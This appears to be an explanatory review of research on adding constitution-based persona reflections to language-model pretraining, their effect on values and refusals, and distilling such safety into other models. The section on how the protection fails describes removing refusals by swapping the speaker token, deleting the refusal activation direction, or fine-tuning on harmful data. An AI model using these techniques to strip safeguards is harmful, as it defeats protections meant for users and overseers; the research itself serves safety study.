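They started with a written set of values they call a constitution. They selected every document that their safety classifier had flagged as harmful, and an equal amount of other text so that the character wouldn't appear only beside harmful material. These came to 51 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. A language model read the constitution and the beginning of each document, up to a random point, and wrote a reflection on what the character would think of the text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and could cite an article of the constitution.

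The team inserted each reflection at that point, after a special token that marked the change of speaker. The model learned to predict both the document and the reflection. The reflections made up only 0.55 percent of the training text.

To study timing, they compared models that saw the reflections throughout pre-training, only in midtraining, or in both. The early and late versions learned to predict the same tokens, so only the order differed. Every version then received the same post-training on answers written in this character's voice.

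Early reflections led the models to rank truthfulness and justice highest in dilemmas that set one value against another, whereas the late version and the unfiltered and filtered models ranked learning and creativity highest. Some of these dilemmas included a risky option, such as deception, and on those the early version did 19 points better than the late one. Neither training stage had used these dilemmas.

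Late reflections were enough to make the models resist adversarial prompts. The late version did as well as the early one or slightly better, and both beat the filtered and unfiltered models. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent practice strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected refusals better when it came last.

On the risky dilemmas, early reflections gave an advantage of only about 4 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The advantage grew to 19 points at 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, which the researchers see as a sign that the method will work better in larger models. The main evidence for starting early therefore comes from one set of large training runs, and the team trained each version once.

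The finding seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where late stories worked almost as well as early ones. The difference may come from the tests. Most of the questions about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* had thousands of matching documents, so a short period of late training could teach the model what AI systems do in such cases. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply general values to situations it had not been prepared for.

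The reflections also had to come from a particular speaker. In the smaller models, third-person comments and plain summaries slightly improved resistance to attacks but left the model's grasp of the constitution close to that of an ordinary model. Reflections on both harmful and harmless documents worked better than reflections on only one kind. A model seems to learn a persona better when its training text shows the same speaker in many situations.

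### Binding the persona to the assistant

A model that has learned this character must still learn that the assistant is this character, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. Under the persona selection model, each post-training answer is evidence about who the assistant is, and answers in the character's style suggest that the assistant is this character.

They tested this by changing the post-training answers. With the original answers from public datasets, the early version lost its advantage on the risky dilemmas. Using the same speaker token in both stages made little difference. So the model seems to have recognised its character mainly by what the character said and how it said it. A developer who added such a persona and then used ordinary post-training data might see little benefit.

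A second test showed that values can pass from pre-training to the assistant. The team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. Averaged over five articles, the early version still cited the missing article 21 percent as often as it had with the full data. The ordinary model, which had no exposure to the missing articles, never cited them. This is strong evidence that the early version's citations came from pre-training. However, citing an article is easier to learn than behaving as it describes.

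### How the protection fails

Small changes to the finished models removed much of their resistance to harmful requests. In one test, Minder and colleagues took the special token that marks who is speaking in a chatbot conversation and replaced it with the ordinary word "assistant". All the models then complied with far more harmful requests, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. Deleting the activation direction that produces refusals had a similar effect.

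The team suggests that a model with a clearer internal picture of harm may be easier to turn towards harm. In the mixture account, the marker was also strong evidence that the character was speaking, because it had come before every reflection in the corpus. Without it, other speakers become more likely. The test shows how much of the models' safety depended on one familiar cue. It doesn't measure how well they resist persona prompts, because those prompts leave the marker in place and ordinary users can't change it when a company runs the model.

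The values were harder to remove. Changing the marker barely affected the models' choices in dilemmas. The versions with early reflections remained the best after both changes and after the chemistry training that weakened every model's refusals.

These value tests all used multiple-choice questions. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. A model could therefore give the honest option a higher probability in these tests but write something else in a long conversation, particularly as another character.

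The method also doesn't remove the unwanted personas, because the model still learns to predict the harmful documents. The reflections only add another persona. Training never teaches the model to produce the token that introduces a reflection, so a hostile character's speech would not by itself lead the model to switch to the good character. Li and colleagues' model, by contrast, does learn to produce its verdicts. The role-play prompts in Minder and colleagues' tests rarely worked on any of the models, so it is still unclear whether the added persona makes a hostile one harder to elicit.

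### Passing the protection to other models

Adding safety text to pre-training is expensive because each new model needs its own training run. Shang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary model can acquire SafeLM's lasting refusals without repeating its pre-training. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's predictions.

The student writes a response to a prompt from SafeLM's safety data. At each position, both models give a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers

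Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.6 to an abusive word and 0.4 to a neutral one, while the teacher, SafeLM, assigns 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is 0.75, and it falls to 0.04 if the student's probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.8. In practice, the team compared only the tokens the student thought most likely. They also trained the student on ordinary conversations to preserve its other abilities.

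The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics, along with average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, taught by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
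| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary safety training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, taught by SafeLM | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, taught by SafeLM | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

The student models kept more of their refusals than models with ordinary safety training, and didn't inherit SafeLM's poor general ability. The benefit was smaller in the Llama models, which tokenize text differently from SafeLM and so needed an extra step to align the predictions.

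The result depended on the student writing the responses. When SmolLM2 instead learned from text written by SafeLM, 15.5 percent of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, slightly more than with ordinary safety training. A safe teacher rarely writes the harmful openings a student might produce, so it has little chance to correct them. The teacher's pre-training also mattered, since the rate was 15.8 percent with a teacher whose safety came only from post-training.

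Harmful fine-tuning overcame the protection fairly easily. When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the student taught by SafeLM gave harmful answers to 51.0 percent of test questions, compared with 57.4 percent for the model with ordinary safety training. When a fifth were harmful, the two were about equal, while SafeLM itself gave harmful answers to 23.2 percent, so much of what SafeLM gained from pre-training did not pass to its students.

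Shang and colleagues had only one safety-trained teacher of this kind, and they tested their language models with direct harmful requests. They also tried the method to make a student forget dangerous biology, using one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as the teacher. After the mathematics training, the student's score on the biology questions rose only from 31.3 to 32.0 percent, compared with a rise from 28.1 to 36.3 percent with a standard method for removing knowledge after training.
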